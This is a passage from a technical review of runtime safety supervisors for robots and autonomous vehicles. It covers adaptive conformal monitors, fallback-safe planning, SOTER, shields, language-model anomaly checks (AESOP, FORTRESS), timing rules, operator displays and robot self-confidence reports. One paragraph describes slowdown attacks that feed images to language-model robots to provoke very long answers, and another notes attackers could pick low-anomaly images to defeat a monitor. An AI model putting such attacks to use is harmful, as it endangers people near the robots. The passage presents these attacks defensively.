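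Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that unfamiliar inputs are a poor sign of danger. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. A run was safe if the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The network coped with different pole masses on average, but did worse under stronger gravity and with some pole lengths. In many of the new settings, the movements were very unlike those in training but the system stayed well within its limits, so a monitor for unfamiliar movements would have raised false alarms.

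Their own monitor predicts how close the vehicle will come to breaking a safety rule. Engineers state the rule in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as staying more than 0.3 m from every wall for the next five steps. The logic also assigns a number, the robustness value, to any predicted path. For collision avoidance this is

ρ = min (distance to obstacle − c), over all obstacles and all steps up to the horizon

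where c is the required distance. If the predicted distances over five steps are 2.3, 1.8, 1.3, 0.8 and 0.5 m, and c is 0.3 m, ρ is 0.2 m. A negative value means that the path breaks the rule.

A network predicts the next five states from the last five, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted ρ is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error. *Adaptive conformal prediction*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, keeps adjusting C while the vehicle drives. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor can compare it with what happened and record by how much it overstated the margin. It sets C so that a share δₜ of the recorded errors exceed it, then updates that share:

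δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − m)

Here m is 1 if the latest error exceeded C (a miss) and 0 otherwise. Lin, Dutta and colleagues chose δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes C larger, and each step without a miss raises δₜ by 0.0005. One miss balances nine steps without one, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% even if conditions change.

A larger C also causes more false alarms. To limit them, the researchers retrained the prediction network on examples it had predicted badly and kept the old version for conditions it already handled well.

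They tested the monitor in two driving simulations. In the first, an F1/10 car drove around a square of hallways using 21 lidar rays, with missing rays or added noise as the unfamiliar conditions. In the second, a race car trained with one other car on the track met up to five. Recall is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. The warning time could be at most five steps.

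| Condition | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1/10, five rays missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | Adaptive | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| F1/10, strong noise | Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | Adaptive | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Race car, five other cars | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
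| | Adaptive | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | Adaptive, retrained | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

In familiar conditions, the adaptive monitor had 90% recall and 56% precision for the F1/10 car, with 4.5 steps of warning. For the race car, the figures were 96%, 75% and 4.9 steps. The adaptive update improved results little for the car with missing rays, where most of the improvement came from retraining. The researchers retrained the network for each kind of disturbance, so the best figures are for a monitor whose network had already been trained on the new conditions.

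Five steps would also be very short notice. At the small vehicle's control period, they would last 0.25 s, while a stop from 10 m/s takes 2 s. To allow time for that stop, the monitor would have to predict at least 41 steps ahead, where its errors would probably be much larger.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With these settings, the allowance C is large enough on at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of T steps. For an F1/10 run of the maximum length, 200 steps, that fraction is 79.5%. C could therefore be too small on as many as 41 steps, and all of them could come just before a crash.

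The method also assumes that the monitor has error-free information about the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. Suppose a dirty lens makes the small vehicle's camera place the wall 3 m too far away. The predicted margin and the margin the monitor later records as true are then both 3 m too large, so they agree and C does not grow. The monitor can adapt to unfamiliar driving conditions, but its sensors still need a separate check.

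### Why an early alarm is useful

An input alarm can come before the state estimate is visibly wrong. If dirt begins to cover the lens when the vehicle is 60 m from the wall, the estimated distance may still be correct and the margin large. An alarm at that point gives the vehicle almost 5 s to slow down or change sensors before the stopping rule would intervene. A monitor that checks only the margin would not react yet, and it may never react if the camera then starts to overestimate the distance.

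Wheatman, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RADICS*, simulated a learned traffic-light controller to measure the benefit of switching away from it early. One monitor handed control to a simple timer when the cars' average speed fell below 4 m/s. A second used the recent flow of arriving cars to simulate the next 100 s, and switched if it predicted such a fall. During five minutes of unfamiliar traffic, the cars averaged 3.42 m/s under the learned controller alone, 4.66 m/s with the first monitor and 5.06 m/s with both. The timer alone would have averaged 5.90 m/s, but it was slower than the learned controller in the traffic that the controller had trained on.

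This was a preliminary test on a system that deteriorates slowly. Wheatman and colleagues exclude plants that a single bad decision can wreck, which they think probably rules out self-driving cars. They also still needed the first monitor, because conditions may change faster than the second can predict.

### Keeping a plan that does not need the camera

A supervisor can avoid finding a new error bound if it prepares a fallback while the old bound still holds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) adds this preparation to *model predictive control*, in which a computer plans several commands ahead, carries out the first and then plans again.

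Their controller makes two plans in every period, both starting with the same command. The normal plan uses the state that a neural network estimates from camera images. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when the network fails, such as speed. The controller computes the reachable set for the fallback plan, allowing for disturbances and normal perception error, and accepts the plan only if the set stays safe and ends in a *recovery set*, a region where a simple policy can keep the plant safe without the camera. For a drone, this could be the set of states in which it has landed in a field. If an alarm comes in the next period, the controller follows the fallback plan it has already checked.

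Black-Box Simplex also stores a plan in advance, but here the plan must work without the suspect sensor. Nothing uses the camera after the alarm, so its error no longer matters. Safety depends on the alarm coming no later than the moment the camera's error first exceeds the normal bound.

Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm to meet that condition. They collect runs in which they know the true state. For each run with an excessive error, they record the anomaly score when the first one occurs. They then set the alarm threshold low enough to catch nearly all of those scores. This limits missed faults rather than false alarms, so the method needs examples of faults. With n such examples, the chance of missing a fault is at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where the engineer chooses δ. Lowering this bound to 1% requires at least 99 faulty runs.

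They tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The perception network had trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the tests included night, rain and snow. The normal error bound was 1.3 m sideways and 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the rate of missed faults in 900 test runs stayed within its bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero for risk limits as low as 5%. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

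Two drone simulations, in which the alarm was assumed to be perfect, showed why the controller has to plan a fallback before a failure. In the first, the camera failed during a landing. A controller without a fallback plan crashed the drone, while the new controller flew it up and away. In the second, the drone had to cross a road on which it must not land. The new controller slowed the drone before the road until it had found a way to reach the far side without the camera. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera failed had to land on the road.

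The guarantee covers the whole system, but it holds only if the calibration runs and later runs come from the same mix of conditions. It weakens as those conditions diverge, and calculating by how much requires further assumptions. An attacker who chooses images with low anomaly scores could invalidate it completely. The fallback is also permanent, because the method has no way to return control after an alarm.

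The small vehicle can brake fully without the camera, so the ordinary stopping rule already ensures that it has an escape. If the alarm comes with the first bad image, the vehicle can brake safely from 11.2 m, however large the camera's error is. If the alarm comes later, the vehicle may already be too close to stop. A car that has to pull over needs to choose its path to the roadside while the camera still works, then follow it using its wheel sensors. At 0.01 m of error per control period, the car could end a four-second manoeuvre 0.8 m from its planned position, so the chosen space has to be at least 0.8 m wider on each side.

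## Deciding which actions must wait for a check

Even with an escape prepared in advance, the supervisor must decide whether an alarm is serious enough to use it. The cause might be a fallen cyclist or an unusual billboard, and telling them apart can take much longer than a control period, so the supervisor needs a rule for what the vehicle may do in the meantime.

An action may start before its check finishes only if the vehicle will still be recoverable even when the check takes as long as it possibly can. Such a check is *asynchronous* because it runs while the vehicle carries out the action. Any other action needs a *synchronous* check, which must finish before the action starts.

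For the small vehicle, the test is the stopping rule with the check time in place of the control period. If a check takes up to 1 s and the controller may accelerate during it, the vehicle can travel 11 m, reach 12 m/s and then need 14.4 m to stop. Adding the half-metre sensor error brings the total to 25.9 m. The table compares this case with stricter limits on the controller, and gives the longest check that still lets the vehicle stop before the wall 30 m away.

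| What the controller may do during the check | Distance needed for a 1 s check | Longest check at 30 m |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at up to 2 m/s² | 25.9 m | 1.24 s |
| Hold its speed | 20.5 m | 1.95 s |
| Slow down at 2 m/s² | 15.9 m | No limit |

Limiting the controller's authority therefore allows more time for the check. In the last row, the vehicle would come to rest after 25 m anyway, so the check has no time limit. The drawback is a slower trip whenever the check turns out to have been unnecessary.

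A vehicle at 10 m/s also keeps moving while a synchronous check runs. Whatever it does while waiting, such as following an earlier plan that has already passed its check, must satisfy the same rule.

### Sorting the actions

An engineer can turn the rule into a procedure:

1. List the actions the controller can take, including carrying on as before.
2. For each action, calculate how long the vehicle can continue before recovery becomes impossible, assuming the controller does the worst that its authority allows.
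3. Measure the slowest check, from the sensor reading to the moment the fallback's command reaches the brakes.
4. Use an asynchronous check if the time in step 3 is shorter than the time in step 2, and a synchronous check otherwise. Require prior approval from a person if a mistake would be irreversible and no automatic check is reliable enough.

| Action | Time until recovery is impossible | Slowest check | Treatment |
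|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 10 m/s, wall at 30 m | 1.95 s | 1 s | Asynchronous check |
| Hold 10 m/s, wall at 18 m | 0.75 s | 1 s | Synchronous check, while slowing down at 2 m/s² |
| Release a trailer on a slope | None | Several minutes, by a person | Prior approval, while parked |
| Brake fully | No limit | None | Goes ahead at once |

Whether an action must wait for a check can change as the wall gets closer, so the supervisor has to repeat step 2 while the vehicle is moving. Full braking never waits, because a fallback that had to wait would fail whenever the check was slow.

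Step 3 is the easiest to get wrong because average times are misleading. In the wheeled robot that Jäger and colleagues built, the slowest decision took nearly 150 times as long as the average one. A formal analysis of that gap is the first item on their list of future work.

Language models' response times vary less in proportion, but they are far longer. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot, timed several such models. GPT-4o-mini had a median response time of 4.4 s, but one response in 20 took longer than 13 s. In a long session with Claude, run without caching of earlier text, the median rose from 17.6 s in the early turns to 85 s in the late ones. A short test at the start of the session would have missed this increase. The paper concludes that simple monitors on the robot itself should enforce time-critical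 limits.

A model that works in several steps adds delay at each one. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a review, estimates the total delay as the number of calls times the sum of model, tool and network time per call. It adds that designers rarely specify what the robot does during that time, and that the problem does not show up in simulators that pause while a model answers.

### SOTER looks two periods ahead

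*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) builds the timing rule into a programming language for robots. The programmer supplies an untrusted controller, a trusted fallback and the fallback's recoverable set. The compiler then generates logic that checks every Δ seconds whether the plant would stay in the set for the next 2Δ seconds, whatever commands it receives. If the plant could leave the set, the fallback takes over.

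The check looks two periods ahead because a takeover has two delays. If the check covered only one period, Δ, the vehicle could pass it and be at the edge of the recoverable set by the next check. The fallback also runs only once every Δ, so it might not issue a command for almost another Δ, and by then the vehicle could be unrecoverable.

With Δ = 0.05 s, the small vehicle needs 11.9 m under this rule, compared with 11.2 m if the fallback can act the moment the check fails. With Δ = 0.5 s, it needs 25.9 m, the same as for a 1 s check. Different hazards can have different values of Δ. Desai and colleagues gave their drone a separate battery supervisor with a longer Δ, because the battery's charge changes more slowly than the drone's position. This supervisor lands the drone if the worst-case drain over 2Δ would leave too little charge to land from the drone's maximum height.

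The drone took 10 s to fly a short course with the untrusted controller alone, but that controller could hit obstacles. It took 14 s with the supervisor and 24 s with only the fallback. In a longer test, the drone flew about 1,500 km over 104 simulated hours. The untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time, and the fallbacks prevented 109 potential failures.

The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. Each time, the decision logic had switched to the fallback, but the computer did not run it in time. If the 109 successes do not include these crashes, the fallback ran too late in almost a quarter of the cases where the drone needed it. The safety proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test did not ensure. Desai and colleagues expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes, but had not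 tested one.

### Restricting choices or correcting them

Another way to avoid waiting is to check actions before the controller chooses one. Researchers who train controllers by trial and error call a supervisor a *shield*, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) distinguishes two kinds. A *preemptive* shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the controller choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

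Suppose the small vehicle is 11.1 m from the wall and can accelerate, coast or brake for the next control period. Accelerating needs 11.2 m and coasting needs 11.0 m. A preemptive shield would limit the controller to coasting and braking. A post-posed shield would let the controller select acceleration, then replace it with a safe action. In the simplest design, the replacement is fixed, such as full braking. If the controller ranks its options, the shield can instead use the highest-ranked safe one, which here is coasting.

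Preemptive and post-posed shields need the same safety analysis. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-posed shield by picking one action from a preemptive shield's list of allowed actions. The two differ in whether the controller receives the limit before or after it chooses an action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a post-posed shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the plant oscillate at the edge of the safe region. In simulations in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), controllers with a preemptive shield outperformed those with a post-posed one.

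A preemptive shield suits a controller that chooses from a few actions. Listing every safe combination of steering angle and braking force is harder, and a network that outputs those numbers directly may have no way to use the list. For small problems, a computer can do the whole analysis in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that computes the shield once, before training starts.

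Post-posed checks have to finish within the control period, and some learned ones now do. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), which takes its safety rule as a written sentence, needs about 42 ms to process the robot's images and under a millisecond more to evaluate them. That would fit into the small vehicle's 50 ms period, leaving about 7 ms for everything else.

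### AESOP: keeping the options open

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that uses a language model to judge whether an anomaly is dangerous. Because the model is too slow to fit in the control loop, AESOP combines it with a fast anomaly detector and a planner that keeps the system safe while it waits for the model's answer.

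The anomaly detector works on text. An object detector lists what is in the camera image, such as "a drone on the red box", and a small language model converts the list into an embedding, a list of numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The anomaly score measures how far the new embedding is from the most similar ones recorded in normal operation. In most tests, the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of normal scenes scored below it.

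They compared this method with asking GPT-4 directly whether a scene was normal. The table's air-taxi scenes are written descriptions, and its driving scenes come from a simulator.

| Detector | Air taxi, accuracy | Driving, anomalies detected | Driving, false alarms | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embedding | 93% | 69% | 5% | 0.03 s |
| Mistral embedding | 94% | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |
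| GPT-4, immediate answer | 75% | 74% | 19% | Not reported |
| GPT-4, step-by-step reasoning | 86% | Not tested | Not tested | 18.9 s |

With MPNet, the whole detector ran at about 20 Hz on a small onboard computer, 357 times as fast as a GPT-4 query over the network. The detector that did best on driving scenes was much slower because its Mistral model alone takes 0.32 s per scene. With that delay, the small vehicle would travel more than 3 m before an alarm.

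The driving results also depend on a perfect list of objects. With the detector's actual output, accuracy with Mistral was at most 70%, partly because the simulator's images differ from the photographs the detector was trained on. On routes missing from the recorded data, Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19%. At 20 frames a second, even a 5% rate means about one false alarm a second, and each one would start a slow query.

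After an alarm, the language model chooses whether the drone should continue or use one of several recovery options, such as landing in a field. In the air-taxi scenes, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of dangerous anomalies and wrongly called for recovery in 10% of harmless ones. GPT-3.5, which the physical drone used, recognised 82% and wrongly called for recovery in 28%, but it answered in 3.1 s on average, compared with 18.9 s for GPT-4. Newer models would probably be more accurate, but the response times measured on the humanoid robot in 2026 are still several seconds.

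AESOP's planner has held up better than the rest of the system. It builds on the fallback-safe predictive control that Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone proposed in 2023, which plans both the task and an escape in every control period. AESOP keeps a recovery plan for each available landing place, and these plans must be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the language model may take to respond. After an alarm, the drone follows this shared stretch, so it can still reach every option given to the model when the response arrives. In practice, the drone slows down and descends while it waits. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone resumes its task.

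Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the start, the drone always stays within its limits and has at least one recovery option. If the model chooses an option, the drone reaches it within a fixed time after the alarm. The proof assumes a correct plant model and an answer within K seconds, and it does not cover whether the chosen option is a good one.

The experiment compared three planners in 500 simulated scenarios. In each, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment, and the language model took up to 1.5 s to choose a landing place.

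| Planner | Reached the chosen landing place |
|---|---|
| Plans a recovery only after the model answers | 15% |
| Keeps recovery plans ready but ignores the delay | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The second planner, based on the 2023 method, kept flying towards its goal until the language model answered, and by then the chosen landing place was often out of reach. This is not quite a fair test of the earlier method, which starts its fallback at the first alarm instead of waiting for a language model to choose one. But the comparison isolates the effect of delay well, since all three planners got their instructions from the same kind of model. AESOP's perfect score follows from its design, because no simulated answer came later than the planner had allowed for.

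The physical drone had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as alternatives. When another drone occupied the red box, the landing drone pulled back and diverted to the blue one. When both boxes were occupied, it went to the holding zone. A keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the language model correctly let the landing continue. There were too few of these demonstrations to estimate a failure rate.

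For the small vehicle, the limits of this approach depend on speed. On the physical drone, the time limit for an answer was 4.3 s. At 10 m/s, the vehicle would travel 43 m in that time and would need 53.5 m of clear space in total. With GPT-4's average response time, it would need almost 200 m.

### Reasoning before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow work before the alarm. While the drone flies normally, FORTRESS asks a vision-language model to point out possible landing places, which takes 5.8 s. Another model takes 4 to 16 s to list what could go wrong in these surroundings, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS stores both results.

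After an alarm, a check that takes 0.011 s compares the embedding of each nearby object's description with the stored dangers. It treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to a stored danger than nearly all known safe descriptions are. The check can recognise new combinations of objects, so a walking robot treated a person and a ladder as safe but a person on a ladder as a hazard. A path planner then looks for a route to a stored landing place that avoids the unsafe areas.

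The fast check was at least as good as asking a reasoning model on the spot. On scene descriptions, the balanced accuracy of its best versions and of the best reasoning model was 97% against 83% for boats, 90% against 86% for road vehicles, and 90% against 87% for the walking robot. But a different embedding model was best for each of the three. The one that scored 97% for boats scored only 73% for the robot, so an engineer would have to test several before choosing.

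FORTRESS still involves some waiting. Its path planner took 1.28 s on average (standard deviation 0.55 s), and it starts again with another landing place if it finds no safe route. The small vehicle would need about 23 m to hold its speed for the average planning time, and 34 m if planning took two standard deviations longer. Stored answers can also go out of date, for example when people walk onto a roof that was empty, so FORTRESS checks for objects again on the way. In simulation, it produced a safe plan in over 90% of cases, while a planner based on AESOP sometimes flew close to hazards such as a fire engine or a rooftop party. Ganai and colleagues leave moving destinations, such as a gap in traffic, to future work.

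Later work confirms that how a robot uses a late answer matters as much as how late it is. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a simulated delivery robot received route advice up to 5 s late. When the robot simply followed the last advice it had received, its success rate fell sharply once the delay passed 2 s and was near zero at 4 s. When it combined the late advice with a fast planner's current scores, it succeeded more than 80% of the time even at 5 s. The advice was always correct at the time the robot asked for it, so the figures measure the effect of delay alone.

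Delay and unfamiliar inputs can also make each other worse. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) reports 4,000 paired simulations of a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model. A delay that was almost harmless with the camera at its familiar angle became a major source of unsafe behaviour when the angle changed. The study covers only one model and one set of tasks, but it is a good reason to measure the tolerable delay under unfamiliar conditions too, since the supervisor is most likely to need a slow check then.

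### When the answer comes late or not at all

The timing rule depends on the slowest possible answer, which nobody can observe for a model on a remote server. Sinha and colleagues queried their model 500 times and set K to 4.3 s, within which 95% of the answers arrived. No answer was late during their flights, but one query in 20 should be late if conditions stay the same. More testing would help only slowly, because it takes about 3,000 queries with no late answers to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 are late.

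A deadline is a simpler solution. The supervisor starts a timer when the action begins, and if no answer has arrived after 1 s, it treats the action as refused and the fallback takes over. The supervisor therefore never waits more than 1 s for an answer, but the fallback intervenes unnecessarily whenever a favourable answer comes late. The AESOP paper leaves the choice of fallback after a timeout to future work. The timer and the fallback must also run on a computer that a slow check can't delay, or the vehicle may crash, as happened with SOTER.

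Attackers can delay a robot by showing it images that make its model produce very long answers. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) recommends setting hard limits on time and answer length, and switching to a smaller model or shortening the answer as the limit approaches. It also found that a monitor can often recognise a slow answer from its first few words, which would let the supervisor slow the vehicle before the deadline.

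A late approval should not count, because it refers to a state the vehicle has already left. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes giving each short sequence of actions a "validity lease". Once the lease expires, the robot needs a new check before it can carry out the remaining actions.

Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, calculates how long such a lease can last. In his example, a vehicle learns by radio where the vehicle ahead is. The gap between them must stay above 3 m and can close at up to 8.5 m/s. The vehicle acts on new information only every 0.3 s, and a message takes 0.1 s to arrive. The gap could therefore shrink by 3.4 m before the vehicle responds, so it must request an update while the gap is still at least 6.4 m. Starting from a gap of 20 m, it can rely on the last message for 1.6 s before requesting another. The calculation assumes that the response restores a safe gap at once.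 Real brakes need time, so the 3 m limit would have to be the edge of the recoverable set, not the distance at which the vehicles collide.

A lost connection is the extreme case of a late answer. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) recommends that every function that depends on a network have a fallback on the robot. Under the timing rule, the vehicle may rely on a remote check only where it could still stop if the connection failed at that moment.

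Delays can also grow when many vehicles need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the cars had also lost their mobile connection to remote staff.

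Measuring response times on an ordinary day would not have revealed the problem. Suppose 20 people each need 30 s to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait 15 minutes. Stopping to wait kept each car within its safe set, but many stopped cars on one street are also a hazard. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, and then announced an update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. If the cars send fewer requests, the queue is shorter, but they have to make more decisions correctly without help.

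### Harmless steps that add up

A check applied to one action at a time can approve a dangerous sequence. If the small vehicle speeds up from 10 m/s to 10.1 m/s, its braking distance grows only from 10 m to 10.2 m. After 50 such steps it is travelling at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop. A limit on the size of each change would allow all 50 steps, but the stopping rule would not, because it uses the resulting speed.

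Position and speed are enough to determine whether the vehicle can stop, but checks on other tasks need a record of earlier steps. A household robot might find a mug, fill it with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. Pouring the water would damage a laptop but not a houseplant, so the check has to track what is in the mug and what is under it.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides such checks for robots, driving systems and software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code or using other programs. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test and a response. The conditions can use the whole history of the task as well as the proposed action. The response may be to stop, carry out a prepared action, have the model reconsider or ask the user. In the paper's example, an agent can send money to a family member without asking, but must wait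 for the user's approval before sending it to anyone else.

The timing rule also applies to software, although synchronous checks are less disruptive there because a program can usually pause without increasing the danger. But many software actions leave no time for recovery. An agent can edit a backed-up file while a check runs, but a payment or a published password may be impossible to take back, so those actions need a synchronous check or prior approval.

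In tests, the rules stopped more than 90% of the unsafe code that an agent tried to run, and all the hazardous tasks given to a simulated household robot. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. Checking a rule took milliseconds, not counting the time a user needs to reply. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. Rules that a language model wrote from a few examples caught 87% of risky code and 71% of the robot's hazards in cases the model had not seen.

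## Showing the limits to operators

An operator who has to approve an action, or take charge of a vehicle after a takeover, must quickly understand what the vehicle can still do safely and for how long, what the supervisor will do next, and whether they have to act. The supervisor works these out from the anomaly score and the reachable set, but the operator rarely needs to see either.

Suppose the small vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 60 m from the wall, when the input monitor raises an alarm about the camera. The supervisor switches to the radar, so automatic braking will start 12.7 m from the wall, which the vehicle will reach in 4.7 s. A poor message would be:

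> CAUTION: perception anomaly 4.6. Safety confidence 87%. Monitor system.

The operator can't tell from this whether the vehicle can still stop, and "monitor system" could mean anything from watching the screen to reaching for the brake. A better message would be:

> Automatic braking in 4 s. No action needed. Camera fault, using radar. Can still stop safely.

The countdown rounds down, so braking can start earlier than the operator expects by at most the time it takes to show the message. Most people need about four seconds to read these 16 words, so the system brakes before it shows the explanation.

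### Reducing a set to a few limits

The small vehicle's recoverable set has only two dimensions, distance and speed, so a display could show it as a chart with a dot for the vehicle. An aircraft may have a dozen state variables, so designers usually hold all but one at their present values and show how far that one can safely change.

With the wall 30 m away and a speed of 10 m/s, the stopping rule gives two such limits. The vehicle could travel at up to 16.8 m/s at its present distance, or come as close as 11.2 m at its present speed. Each limit is correct only while the other quantity stays the same. An operator who relied on both and drove at 16 m/s to within 12 m of the wall would hit it at nearly 12 m/s, even with full braking from that point.

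A designer can choose separate limits on distance and speed that are safe in combination, such as staying at least 15 m away and below 11.6 m/s. But those limits would forbid driving at 16 m/s from 30 m away, which is safe. A countdown to braking doesn't show that braking will start sooner if the vehicle accelerates.

### Airline crews near the limits

In *Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Maneuvering Envelope Information for Situational Awareness*, Lombaerts, Schuet and colleagues tested limits of this kind with airline pilots. They reduced a flight model from nine variables to two, airspeed and the angle of climb or descent. They then computed the states in which the aircraft can fly steadily, and used reachability analysis to add the states it can enter from steady flight and safely leave. The computer estimated the wings' lift and drag from sensor data, so the limits could change if ice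 built up.

The pilots saw the results as amber and red markings for airspeed, vertical speed and bank angle on their main flight display. Red on the vertical speed scale, for example, meant the aircraft could not return to steady flight within 5 s. The limits depended strongly on each other. In one case, the bank angle at which the aircraft would stall fell from about 70 degrees at 222 knots to almost zero at 142 knots. If the aircraft was outside the steady-flight region, there might be no safe airspeed at its current climb angle, so the computer used the nearest point inside a box within that region.

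Ten two-person crews flew difficult approaches in a full-motion simulator at NASA, with the conventional displays and with the new ones. Half the pilots used the new displays first. In one scenario, ice on the wings raised the aircraft's stall speed. The conventional display took its minimum speed from stored tables that ignored ice, and six of the ten crews went past the actual limit without knowing it. The limit included a safety buffer, so they had not necessarily stalled. With the new displays, the crews extended the flaps at higher speeds and kept significantly larger margins on average.

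The second scenario was less clear. A misplaced stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, pushed the nose up as the crew abandoned a landing and climbed away. Six crews kept a larger margin of elevator control with the new displays, three kept a smaller one, and one kept about the same. Only a few pilots understood why the speed limit had become stricter, and one crew thought it was a software error. A message about the stabiliser had appeared on another display, but the pilots had to connect it to the stricter limit themselves. The researchers had not explained the scenarios because they wanted to find out whether the limits were intuitive.

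This scenario also showed a drawback of reducing the set to a few limits. The elevators could run out of safe travel while airspeed and vertical speed were both within their limits. One likely reason is that the calculation assumed steady flight, but the pilots were in the middle of a demanding manoeuvre.

The results don't isolate the effect of showing the limits, because the new displays also predicted the flight path up to five minutes ahead and gave alerts 45 s and 10 s before an expected conflict. Still, the icing result is good evidence that experienced pilots can't easily sense when a limit has moved, and that they change how they fly when a display shows it.

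Operators can also feel limits through the controls. *Supplementing haptic feedback through the visual display of flight envelope boundaries* describes a side stick that signals flight limits by touch. Pilots were less willing to accept the system because they were not always sure what the signals meant. The designers therefore added the limits to the main display, along with the size and direction of each signal, and tested this with 15 Airbus pilots and an instructor. Pilots in an earlier experiment had clearly preferred having the stick signals, although these did not significantly improve performance or safety, so designers need to measure what operators do as well as ask what they prefer.

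### Reports of a robot's own confidence

An operator who can choose between driving a robot and letting it drive itself needs a forecast for the whole task. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe a way to calculate one, called machine self-confidence. The computer simulates the task many times and compares each result with a target that the user has set. If U is the average amount by which results exceed the target, counting failures as zero, and L is the average shortfall, counting successes as zero, the score is

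(U − L) / (U + L)

It runs from −1, when every result falls short, to 1, when none does.

The score combines the size of the results with their probability, which can mislead an operator. In one example, the robot is equally likely to beat its target by 25 points or miss it by 5. U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67, although the robot misses its target half the time. An engineer who used this score for the small vehicle would have to give a crash a very large penalty or show the probability of a crash separately.

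A low score doesn't reveal its cause either. Israelsen and colleagues show that a robot can get the worst possible score because its planning software did not finish calculating, even when the route offers a good chance of success. The operator should rerun the planner in that case, but choose another route if the route is the problem. Their framework therefore has five separate factors, including the robot's past performance and how well its model matches reality. They had worked out detailed calculations for only two, the expected outcome and the quality of the planner.

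In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested the outcome score on 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Falling into a crater ended the task. Before some tasks, the participant saw one of five labels for the robot's confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants the label came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others the computer picked it at random.

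Participants failed significantly less often with accurate labels than with none. They also abandoned more tasks, so fewer failures did not always mean more successes. The labels barely changed how much participants said they trusted the robot, while its driving had a large effect.

More worryingly, participants tended to follow the labels whether or not they were accurate, so a confidence report from a badly calibrated robot could be worse than none. The tasks were short and only a small bonus was at stake, so trained operators of real vehicles might be more sceptical. But they would also have less time to check.

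A report made before the task also goes out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by the same three researchers, describes a robot that updates its report when something unexpected happens. A fast check uses the robot's earlier simulations to calculate the total probability of all positions less likely than the measured one. If this probability falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the task again and displays a new label.

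In ten demonstrations, the researchers put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, the label changed to "very bad confidence", and the human supervisor steered the robot around the box by remote control. The label then changed to "very good", and the robot finished the task. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstrations show that the method works technically but not that other people would use it well.

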